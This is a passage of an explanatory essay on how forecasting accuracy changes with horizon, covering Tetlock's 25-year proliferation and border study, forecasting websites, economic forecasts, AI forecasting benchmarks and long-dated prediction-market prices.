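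*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, uses another measure, the "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about an event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Between 5 and 25 years ahead, experts' scores on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. Scores for border forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

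These numbers are high, and even the lowest is far above chance. But they depend on the mix of questions, because easy comparisons, such as ranking Pakistan above Sweden, push the measure up.

### What the proliferation experts knew

The experts and non-experts were about equally well calibrated on proliferation. The experts' lead came from better discrimination, with a discrimination term in the Brier score of 0.046, compared with 0.023 for the non-experts. The average 25-year forecasts for the five leading suspects show how the experts discriminated better.

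| Country | Declared nuclear power by 2022? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |

The non-experts knew which five countries to worry about. On average they gave no other country on the list more than 14%. But they put all five close to 50%, so they had little idea which of them would test a bomb. If we score the averages in the table, the non-experts get 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. The experts get 0.13, even though they wrongly thought Iran was slightly more likely than not to get the bomb.

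The results don't support Tetlock and colleagues' suspicion that specialists might raise false alarms because a dangerous world makes their speciality look important. When proliferation experts gave an event a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for non-experts (37 of 83). For forecasts about borders, the figures were 24% for experts and 27% for non-experts.

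The study calls these "false positive rates", a term that more often means the share of non-events that forecasters wrongly expected to happen. By that definition, the two groups were nearly equal on proliferation. The experts gave a probability above 50% in 15 of their 801 forecasts about things that did not happen (1.9%), and the non-experts in 37 of 1,760 (2.1%). The groups differed much more on events that did happen, with the experts giving 68% of these a probability above 50%. The non-experts did so for 29%, and often answered exactly 50%.

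In notes from 1997, one specialist wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but powerful forces deterred them. The specialist thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that sanctions were too weak to overcome nationalist feeling there. The notes put North Korea five to ten years from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later. The specialist was unsure about the Middle East, because Israel and the United States were watching it.

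The political scientist Etel Solingen, one of the commentators, suggests that the generalists were following a popular theory of the time, that states with nuclear-armed rivals and unreliable protectors would eventually want their own bomb. President Kennedy had reasoned similarly in 1963, when he foresaw 25 or more nuclear powers. As we would expect if Solingen is right, the generalists gave higher chances than the experts to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But they also gave higher chances on the twelve entries that the theory did not single out, 8% compared with the experts' 4%, so they may simply have known less and hedged.

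Daniel Treisman, another commentator, suggests that the two topics differ because expertise should help most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear bomb takes particular technology, money and political motives, and a specialist can check a country for each. Borders change for many different local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on Sri Lanka, Canada and the Congo at once. Tetlock and colleagues think this sounds right, but Treisman offered the explanation after seeing the results. They propose testing it by giving novices a checklist of the steps to a bomb and seeing whether they become "instant experts" on proliferation. If he is right, a checklist should help less with forecasts about borders.

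### The gain from averaging

Tetlock and colleagues also pooled the forecasts. Some gain was certain, because for any single question

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + variance of the pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the individual probabilities, p̄ is their average and o is the outcome. The typical forecaster's error therefore equals the error of the average forecast plus a penalty for how much the forecasters disagree. Take the experts' 25-year forecasts for Pakistan, which averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The typical expert had an error of about 0.084 + 0.073, or 0.157, while the average forecast had an error of only 0.084.

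The pooled forecasts did better than this guarantee. With enough people in the pool, they beat the base rate on both topics at every horizon, including the five-year proliferation questions, where individual experts had only tied it. They were also more accurate than most of their individual members. Adding the first few forecasters improved accuracy the most, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

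A more elaborate way of combining the forecasts, based on how far each person had moved from the base rate, did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people had different pieces of useful information about the nearer future, which the elaborate method could combine, whereas their disagreements about the distant future were mostly random error. The comparison somewhat favours the elaborate method because it started from the true base rates, which were calculated with hindsight. The plain average did not use these rates, so it is the better guide to what a forecaster could have achieved in 1997.

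### A result that depends on three countries

The proliferation result comes from 15 experts and a handful of events. Of the five "yes" answers at 25 years, one was for India and two each were for Pakistan and North Korea, because Tetlock asked about those two countries in both years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other, so the forecasters effectively faced two episodes, one in South Asia and one in North Korea.

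According to the reply, a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with a false-positive rate of 4%. But the 82% is based on only one event, Pakistan's nuclear tests, which nine of the eleven experts who answered in 1997 gave at least a 30% chance.

The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The difference between experts and non-experts on proliferation is highly significant (p < .001), but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, six of which are about Pakistan. In another analysis, horizon and expertise together explained only 5% of the variation in people's scores.

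The answer scale also caused a problem, because many participants thought the chances were well below 10% and had to round. Zero made up 65% of all answers, and someone who believed the risk was 4% gave the same answer as someone who believed it was 0.1%. Rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but Tetlock and colleagues had to replace every zero with 1% to keep the log score finite. Proliferation experts still had better log scores (0.12 against 0.18), but those scores depend partly on the replacement.

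The topics were also unusually favourable. To give forecasters a "sporting chance", Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, which changed in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. The results don't show how well experts can forecast recessions, elections or new technologies that far ahead.

We also can't infer much about other periods from the study, because Tetlock asked about borders only in 1997, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up. If he had asked in 1988, the same kinds of people would have had to foresee more than a dozen new states appearing within five years, and their scores might have been far worse.

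### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a contest between two schools of thought. *Radical sceptics* think long-range political forecasting is futile because small accidents can send history down a different path. *Moderate meliorists* think only some things remain predictable for a long time, and that researchers can find out which.

The Arab Spring is a good case for the sceptics. In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire after the police took his scales, and within months several governments had fallen. Tetlock and Gardner point out that poverty, corruption and repression had been just as visible for decades, and that an observer who called the region a powder keg in any earlier year would have seen no such upheaval. Meliorists can reply that an engineer can't say when a house on a hillside will slide, but can judge from the slope and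 the soil how fast the risk builds up. The 25-year questions required forecasters to judge risk in this way.

An obvious objection to the proliferation result is that most of the questions were easy. South Africa and Brazil had given up their weapons programmes, and experts who followed proliferation news could safely put the probability at zero. Sceptics argue that without those questions, the experts' lead disappears.

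Tetlock and colleagues reject the objection about easy questions. They answer that experts still beat generalists on the three countries that went nuclear, on those three plus Iran, and on a larger set that adds Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first test doesn't help their case, because whoever gives the highest probabilities wins when the list contains only events that happened. The larger sets are fairer because they also penalise false alarms. The five leading suspects in the table above make a reasonable test of this kind, and the experts' lead there is large, so the objection fails, at least for these experts and these countries.

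The possibility that the experts were just lucky is harder to rule out. In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues looked for countries that had tested a nuclear bomb but might plausibly not have, or the reverse. Only Iran seemed a close call. They then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008. The experts' lead grew, because they had given Iran a slightly higher chance than the non-experts had. The average gap between the two groups' scores, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, rose from 0.40 to 0.43.

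They then imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts still led, by a smaller margin of 0.36. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues are less confident, saying the lead "would vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. A nuclear war would have put non-experts ahead on the study's separate war questions, because the experts had thought war less likely. On the border questions, experts and non-experts would have been level if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

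These checks are useful, but they rely on a few people informally judging, in hindsight, what nearly happened, and hindsight tends to make the actual course of events look inevitable. Experts in the original study also gave Tetlock the excuse that "it almost happened." He uses the argument more fairly than they did because he looked for close calls on both sides, but nobody can observe how close Iran really came.

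The proliferation result is enough to reject the strongest sceptical claim, that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead better than a simple rule can. But it can't show how many other topics are like proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues concede that expertise gave no advantage on questions about borders, and that it would be unwise to draw sweeping conclusions from so little evidence.

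Tetlock and colleagues would like both schools to state their predictions before the next study. A sceptic might predict that expertise has no effect on accuracy beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale as the 0.40 above. A meliorist might predict an effect of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A second result of 0.40 would then be four standard deviations from the sceptic's prediction but little more than one from the meliorist's. The two sides would still have to agree on the questions, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that this choice could skew the results. If all the countries are like Norway, everyone will look brilliant, and if all are like Iran, the experts will look useless. Whoever writes the questions for 2049 therefore has to forecast which ones will be hard.

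## How fast does accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

In Tetlock's study of nuclear weapons and borders, forecasters made bigger errors at 25 years than at five, partly because more events happen in 25 years. The rate at which accuracy declines is hard to measure because the questions change along with the horizon. On public forecasting websites, people score about as well on distant questions as on near ones, probably because they choose easier distant questions. Economists forecast the same few quantities at every horizon, so the decline is clearer in their forecasts. One British institute's growth forecasts did worse than simple statistical models beyond about five years. The best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as skilled people, but the tests mostly cover horizons of weeks and months.

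### The same question or different questions

Researchers can compare forecasts of the same question made at different dates (a *within-question* comparison) or forecasts of different questions with different horizons (a *between-question* comparison). The two methods can give opposite answers.

Suppose forecasters must predict the outcomes of ten close elections and ten border disputes. Three months before the elections, they know nothing useful, so they give each challenger a 50% chance. A week before, they give their favourite in each election an 80% chance, and eight of the ten favourites win. Five years before the deadline for the border disputes, they know only that about one dispute in ten leads to a change, so they give each a 10% chance. A year before the deadline, they have ruled out a change in eight of the disputes and give the other two a 50% chance each, and one of those two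 borders moves.

| Questions | Early forecast | Brier score | Late forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten elections | Three months ahead | 0.25 | One week ahead | 0.16 |
| Ten border disputes | Five years ahead | 0.09 | One year ahead | 0.05 |

In each row, the forecasts improve as the date approaches. Yet the five-year forecasts about borders score better than the one-week forecasts about elections, so pooling all the forecasts would make accuracy appear to rise as the horizon lengthens. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

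The early forecasters knew nothing beyond the base rate in either case, so their two scores differ only because the events happen at different rates. Measuring skill against the base rate removes this distortion and gives both sets of early forecasts a skill of zero. But two sets of questions with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty, and no formula corrects for that.

A within-question comparison avoids the problem, because the question stays the same. The trouble is that the improvement it finds is almost guaranteed. Let p₁ be an early forecast, p₂ a later one and o the outcome. If the later forecast is calibrated and takes account of everything that went into the earlier one, then on average over many questions

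(p₁ − o)² = (p₂ − o)² + (p₂ − p₁)²

The forecasters' gain equals the average squared size of their revisions. In the election example, each forecast moved by 30 percentage points, and 0.3² is 0.09, the difference between 0.25 and 0.16. Anyone who learns something over time and reacts sensibly will score better later. Comparing early and late scores measures how fast useful news arrives, but an early forecast can be far worse than a late one and still beat every simple baseline.

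Tetlock used a third design, asking the same people on the same day about the same countries at several horizons. This keeps the topic constant, so the main thing left to correct for is the base rate. The design would be a good model for other studies, although it takes 25 years to complete.

### Forecasting websites

The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts on the same questions at different times, up to about 14 months ahead. As the formula implies, its volunteers' early claims of certainty were less reliable than their late ones.

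*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, makes both kinds of comparison using data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older and more informal website where anyone can declare how a question came out. It covers about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus, each the crowd's median at some moment, and about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook. The longest horizon was 3.8 years on Metaculus and 10.2 years on PredictionBook, but half the forecasts on each site had horizons of about four months or less, and three-quarters had horizons of less than a year.

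On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasts of the same question generally became more accurate as its resolution approached. When comparing different questions, niplav found almost no relationship between horizon and accuracy. On PredictionBook, the correlation between a question's horizon and its Brier score was −0.05 across 13,356 questions, so questions with longer horizons got very slightly better scores. On Metaculus it was −0.01 across 557 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.81). A 2021 analysis by Dillon, which niplav cites, also found better scores at longer horizons.

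niplav also pooled all the forecasts without regard to which question they belonged to. On Metaculus, longer horizons then went with slightly worse scores, by about 0.005 per year, and the result looks highly significant (p < 0.001). It's much weaker than it looks, because the test treats 48,000 forecasts as independent when they concern only 557 outcomes. On PredictionBook the pooled relationship had the opposite sign.

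niplav's explanation for the between-question result is that people prefer to ask long-range questions about things that change in a regular way, such as population or climate. Some systems do become easier to predict further ahead. A double pendulum swings so chaotically that nobody can say where it will be in a few seconds, but in an hour it will be hanging straight down.

The way of measuring horizons probably contributed too. niplav counted the time until a question resolved, and many questions can resolve early in only one direction. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that a company will go bankrupt within five years. If it fails in the second month, the forecast counts as a two-month one and gets a very poor Brier score of 0.90. If it survives, the same forecast counts as a five-year one and scores 0.0025. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would therefore seem to do badly at short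 horizons and well at long ones.

niplav then tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing, by fitting curves that climb towards a Brier score of 0.25 and noting where they reach 0.24. One type of curve put that point at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another put it at 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook. When niplav fitted curves to each question separately, the average for the first type came out at more than 10²⁰ years.

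niplav warns readers not to believe these numbers too much, and the method has a deeper flaw. A score of 0.25 represents ignorance only when events are as likely as not. When events are rarer, the average score may never come near 0.25 however far ahead people look. A better estimate would ask when forecasters stop beating the base rate.

The data therefore can't support an extrapolation to decades. niplav expects the between-question pattern to reverse eventually, because small accidents have more time to grow over longer horizons and today's information becomes less relevant.

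### Questions that forecasters choose themselves

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon in predictions it had made about its grants. By March 2022 it had recorded 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and it had judged 743 of those 1,345 true or false. About half of its predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more.

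The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from assigning every prediction a 50% probability. Open Philanthropy attributes most of this modest success to good calibration and thinks it had more room to improve in discrimination. The forecasters therefore had little skill to lose as the horizon grew. Someone who can barely tell which grants will succeed one year ahead may do about as well four years ahead.

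The foundation says only that shorter forecasts were no easier "among the short- and long-term forecasts we're choosing to make". That limit matters because people who write their own questions can pick long-range ones they feel able to answer. The scored predictions may also be a somewhat biased sample, because many overdue ones were waiting to be scored until the grant came up for renewal.

Waiting for results can distort the sample more directly. Prieto (2023) examined 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. A question asked in 2019 with a six-year deadline could have resolved by then only if the event had come early. Any analysis of such a set by horizon therefore includes all the short questions but only these early cases among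 the longest ones.

### Economic forecasts

Economic forecasters don't have this freedom to choose. They have to predict growth and inflation every year, so their ten-year forecasts cover the same quantities as their one-year forecasts. Their forecasts can also be compared with obvious, simple baselines. But the results cover only a couple of variables.

*Assessing Forecast Accuracy* (Dixon, 2026), published by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), examines the forecasts the institute produced between 1992 and 2023, at horizons of up to ten years. It compares them with three kinds of mechanical forecast. A *random walk* predicts that the latest value will continue. An *autoregressive model* predicts a variable from its own past values. A *Bayesian vector autoregression* predicts several variables from the past values of all of them, with its estimates kept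 close to prior expectations so that noise affects them less.

NIESR's inflation forecasts were more accurate than these models' at nearly all horizons and showed no significant bias. Its forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) were more accurate than the models' mainly in the short to medium term, and less accurate beyond about five years. They were also too high on average, increasingly so at longer horizons, and this bias became significant at about five years.

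Dixon suspects that NIESR's long-range forecasts still contained useful information, which its optimism swamped. The average squared error of any set of forecasts has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

An imaginary institute makes forecasts that are one percentage point too high on average, with errors that vary around that average by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its average squared error is 1 + 2.25, or 3.25. An unbiased model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 points has a lower average squared error, 2.89. If the institute subtracted one point from every forecast, its average squared error would fall to 2.25, below the model's. The institute predicted the differences between years more accurately than the model did, but its forecasts were too high overall.

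Financial crises are an obvious alternative explanation for NIESR's weaker long-range forecasts, since hardly anyone foresees them years ahead. When Dixon left out the major crisis years, the Bayesian model's long-range advantage over NIESR collapsed, but the autoregressive model's remained, so crises can't be the full explanation.

Dixon proposes correcting the bias separately at each horizon, which would be worth testing. But an institute that wants to correct its ten-year forecasts in 2026 has to estimate the bias from forecasts it made in 2016 or earlier, and the bias may have changed since then. Three decades also contain only three non-overlapping ten-year periods, so the result at the longest horizons rests on far fewer independent observations than there are forecasts.

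A loss of accuracy does less harm if forecasters know about it. Someone who expects growth of 2% can reflect their uncertainty about a distant year by assigning meaningful probability to a wide range of outcomes. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* describes a New York Fed analysis in which the economist Marco Del Negro tested whether professional forecasters did this. Del Negro examined the probability that participants in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1982 to 2022 gave to growth or inflation landing far from their central forecast.

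At horizons of less than a year the participants were underconfident, and large misses happened less often than they had allowed for. At one to two years they were significantly overconfident. They knew less about the second year and didn't widen their ranges enough to reflect it. The analysis stops at two years, so it doesn't show how overconfident the same people would be at ten. But it suggests that a person's probability for the distant future deserves more scepticism than their probability for next quarter.

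### AI systems catch up with skilled forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so in principle they could produce a much larger record of forecasts at every horizon than human experts have. In 2026 the best of them became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions researchers normally use.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Half of an entrant's overall score comes from "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half comes from "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and crowd platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading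 system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". It means that the institute could not reject the hypothesis that a system was as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which is no evidence of a gap. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16, which leaves a fair chance that they were still somewhat behind. The AI systems appeared stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

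Good Judgment objected in several articles. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it makes some good points. Its article *Not So Fast* says that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

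The superforecasters also had to answer many questions in little time and without forming teams, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. About eight people answered each question on average, while even a basic commercial project uses at least 16, who can discuss and revise their forecasts. Since teamwork and frequent revision helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the 2024 scores probably understate how accurate superforecasters can be.

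In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that humans still had a large lead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. It dismissed early signs of parity on dataset questions as noise, because three of the four Google DeepMind models that had been ahead of the superforecasters in March had fallen behind them by April. That was reasonable at the time, but by July Cassi's system ranked ahead on market questions as well.

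A summer tournament run by Metaculus avoids most of these objections, because people and machines answered the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

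so a lead of 0.26 points is tiny. If the bots gave the actual outcome 60%, the professionals gave it about 60.2%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had trailed by 20 points, which is like giving 49% where the professionals gave 60%. By the spring of 2026 the gap was down to 1.25 points.

A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points. The true difference could therefore be around six points in either direction, roughly the difference between forecasts of 60% and 56%. This puts the best bots close to parity with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot.

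Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier statement that its professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That lead had almost disappeared by the spring. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a public contest. He compares such results to exhibition matches, and discloses that he works with Preseen, which builds such systems.

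### Are the machines copying the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench can give entrants the current market price. Good Judgment points to the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on the market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had done significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance even if all were exactly as good as the market. One of Cassi's entries and the superforecasters' median came closest to passing the corrected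 test.

Parity on the market questions may therefore mean that both sides roughly matched the market. Copying a good price is sensible for someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but it helps much less with long-range questions, because many have no active market and prices for distant events have their own biases. A system's score on questions with a market price is weak evidence of how accurately it would forecast without one.

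### How far ahead have AI systems been tested?

ForecastBench asks questions with horizons from a week to ten years. Good Judgment notes that only a fraction have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The longer-range questions that require more judgment are still pending, according to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Any ten-year forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024 will resolve in 2034.

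The machines' record is even shorter. An entry joins the main ranking 50 days after submission, and the preliminary one typically after about ten days. The Cassi entry that Dominus examined is labelled "2026-05-10". If that is the date it joined, its scored forecasts had horizons of at most three months by August. By then, the superforecasters' scores could include forecasts with horizons of two years, and the statistical adjustment has to correct for this difference.

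The Forecasting Research Institute's July report gives scores by question type but not by horizon, so it doesn't show how quickly the systems' accuracy falls. Metaculus's tournaments are shorter by design. In the spring edition, which began on 7 January, every question resolved by the end of May.

In these results, AI systems matched skilled people at horizons of up to a few months, but it isn't clear whether they would compare better or worse at ten years. De Neufville thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do, since a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travel plans for another. Such research helps when the answer is a few weeks away and the clues already exist, but it would probably help much less on a question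 about 2036.

But de Neufville also points out that the systems can use historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. People often skip that work because it takes too long. Base rates should remain useful at long horizons, where there is little else to go on. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" and will struggle when data are scarce and conditions are changing. But human forecasters also have only the past to learn from, and NIESR's economists did worse at long range than models that used only past data.

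Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems at least as good as the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and says researchers now need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. AI systems are conspicuously weak on questions about AI itself. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they also did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, will B follow?" Many long-range forecasts depend on a chain of such steps.

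Companies already publish long-range forecasts, although this evidence isn't yet available. For example, Preseen forecasts whether the NASDAQ share index will fall at least 65% from its peak by the end of 2030.

### Testing AI systems on the past

Researchers could get long-range results sooner by *backtesting*, which means asking a system about past events while withholding the answers. If they gave a system only what people knew in 2015 and asked it about 2025, they could score its ten-year forecasts within a day. Like Tetlock, they could also ask about the same subject at one, two, five and ten years, but with thousands of questions instead of dozens.

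A language model may have learned the outcome of any event that happened before its training data ended, and telling it to ignore those outcomes doesn't reliably work. A fair backtest can therefore only cover the time since the training data ended. In December 2026, a model with data up to the middle of 2025 can be tested over a horizon of about 18 months at most. A ten-year test would need a model trained only on text written before the end of 2016, and such a model might be much less capable than current ones.

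Search tools can also reveal the answer if they return a page with the wrong date or an article that was updated after the event. Even without leaks, people who write questions about 2015 today know which subjects became important, so their choice of questions can give the forecaster clues, as a question about a pandemic in 2020 would. And developers who try many versions of a system on the same old questions will tend to keep the version that happened to score best on those questions.

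Good Judgment describes a careful backtest by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The newspaper took steps to keep later information from the system. The AI did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on the market, as its written explanations showed. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, the market at a little over 90% and the AI, at one point, at less than 90%. Rates were cut, but one meeting isn't enough to judge whose probability was best. Even the earliest forecasts were made far too close to the decisions to test long-range skill.

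Simulated worlds avoid the problem of leaked answers. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test AI forecasts of what would happen under different conditions. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, count how often each outcome occurs, and compare a forecast of 20% with the true frequency. No one can do this for a real event that happens once. Researchers could also use this method to measure how accuracy falls between ten turns ahead and 200. Accuracy would probably fall more slowly in the game than in real politics or economics, because the game has fixed rules and a known list of possible events.

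## What do prediction-market prices say about events years away?

Journalists often report a prediction-market price as a probability, which is reasonably accurate for many events a few days away. Prices for events years away have a problem that other kinds of forecast don't, because a trader's money stays in the contract until it settles and could have earned a return elsewhere. Economists expect this to pull the prices of distant events towards 50 cents. Studies of real markets have found prices shifted in that direction, usually more so further from settlement, but most of their data come from the last few months before the outcome.

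### The cost of tying up money

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens within five years, and a trader is certain it won't. If the contract sells for 10 cents, the trader can pay 90 cents for the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. The trader expects a 10-cent profit after five years. A bond paying 4% a year would turn 90 cents into $1.09 in that time, so it is the better investment unless the market pays interest.

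The bet beats the bond only if the opposite contract costs less than 1/1.04⁵, or 82 cents. The original contract must therefore cost more than

1 − 1/1.04⁵ = 0.178

or about 18 cents. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 15 cents while everyone else was sure that the event would not happen, because nobody else would gain by betting against them.

The trader doesn't have to wait the full five years. If the price drops from 10 cents to 5 within a year, the opposite contract rises from 90 cents to 95, and the trader can sell it for a profit of 5.6%. But even a trader who is right about the event makes that profit only if other traders change their minds soon.

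Most traders are less than certain. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give a more general rule. They write β for the number of dollars at settlement that a trader values as much as one dollar today. For someone comparing the market with a 4% bond over five years, β is 1.04⁵, or 1.22. A trader who puts the chance of the event at q and sees a price of p will buy only if

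q > pβ

and will bet against the event only if

1 − q > (1 − p)β

Anyone whose belief falls between these limits does not trade. Adding the two conditions together shows that two people will take opposite sides of a contract only if their probabilities differ by more than β − 1, which is 22 percentage points over five years. The table gives the figures for other horizons, again with a 4% bond and no interest from the market.

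| Years to settlement | Someone certain of "no" bets only above | Someone certain of "yes" buys only below | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | 96 cents | 4 points |
| 2 | 8 cents | 92 cents | 8 points |
| 5 | 18 cents | 82 cents | 22 points |
| 10 | 32 cents | 68 cents | 48 points |
| 20 | 54 cents | 46 cents | over 100 points |

If a market pays no interest, no price for a 20-year contract attracts both a buyer and a seller, even if they are certain of opposite outcomes. Together they would put up a dollar now and get back a dollar in 20 years, when a dollar invested in the bond would have more than doubled. Such a market could not have priced Tetlock's 25-year questions unless some traders had motives other than profit.

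The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a site where people stake real money on socially important events far in the future. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compares the open bets with what the same money might earn in a stock-market index, and calls the site "dysfunctional and poorly-structured" as a prediction market.

### Why prices move towards 50 cents

The cost of tying up money for years can bias prices as well as reduce trading. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, points out that the two sides of a contract put up different amounts. For example, a contract that settles in two years might really be worth 20 cents. If it sells for 18 cents, a buyer puts up 18 cents and expects to make 2, a return of 11%. If it sells for 22 cents, someone betting against it puts up 78 cents and also expects to make 2, a return of only 2.6%. If a bond pays 8% over those two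 years, only the first bet is worth making. Traders therefore correct prices that are too low but leave ones that are too high. Above 50 cents, betting against the contract takes less money than buying it, so prices tend to end up too low.

Page and Clemen reach the same result by considering which traders drop out. With a β of 1.1 and a price of 80 cents, people who put the chance between 78% and 88% do not trade. That range extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so the market is likely to lose more buyers than sellers, and the price falls. This argument holds only if the most common beliefs are further from 50% than the price is. They often will be, because a trader with a fixed budget can buy more cheap contracts than expensive ones, which pulls prices somewhat towards 50 cents even when settlement is immediate.

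*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) presents these as different explanations, but their algebra is nearly the same. In Maresca's restatement of Antweiler's model, a trader bets against an event only if the price exceeds 1 − 1/β, which is 18 cents in the first example. Traders also enter the market at exactly the same beliefs as in Page and Clemen's model. The models differ in how much traders stake. Page and Clemen's traders commit their whole budget, while Antweiler's are cautious and stake more the further their beliefs are from the price.

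Economists call this pattern the *favourite-longshot bias*, a term from horse racing. Prices are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The bias may also arise because people overestimate small chances or enjoy betting at long odds, so finding it in a market does not prove that tied-up money caused it.

The simple model also fails at the extremes. It implies that nobody will pay more than 1/β for a contract, yet Page and Clemen observed trades above that price in markets with a year or more to run. They suggest that the remaining traders may like gambling or want to use the price to send the public a message. If so, the price of a very unlikely distant event may depend on these unusual traders.

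### The Iowa markets and Intrade

The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988, provided early evidence that prices are accurate well before an event. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the markets' prices with 964 national polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer than the poll to the final vote split 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, it beat the polls in every election, with an average error of 2.65 percentage points, compared with 4.49 for the polls.

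"Long run" here means months. The earlier paper *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2003) defines it as "weeks or months in advance". The 964 polls also cover only five outcomes. Raw polls are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they measure how people would vote today and swing sharply after each party's convention.

The Iowa results are less relevant to the bias than they may seem. The contracts paid one cent for each percentage point of the vote, so their prices estimated vote shares rather than probabilities. In a two-party race, those prices stay fairly close to 50 cents, so a pull towards 50 cents barely changes them.

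The 2003 paper argued that the prices needed no adjustment for interest, because money inside the market earned none. However, traders could earn interest by keeping their money elsewhere. The lost interest matters little to someone who has at most $500 in an Iowa account for a few months, but over five years it produces the 18-cent gap in the first example.

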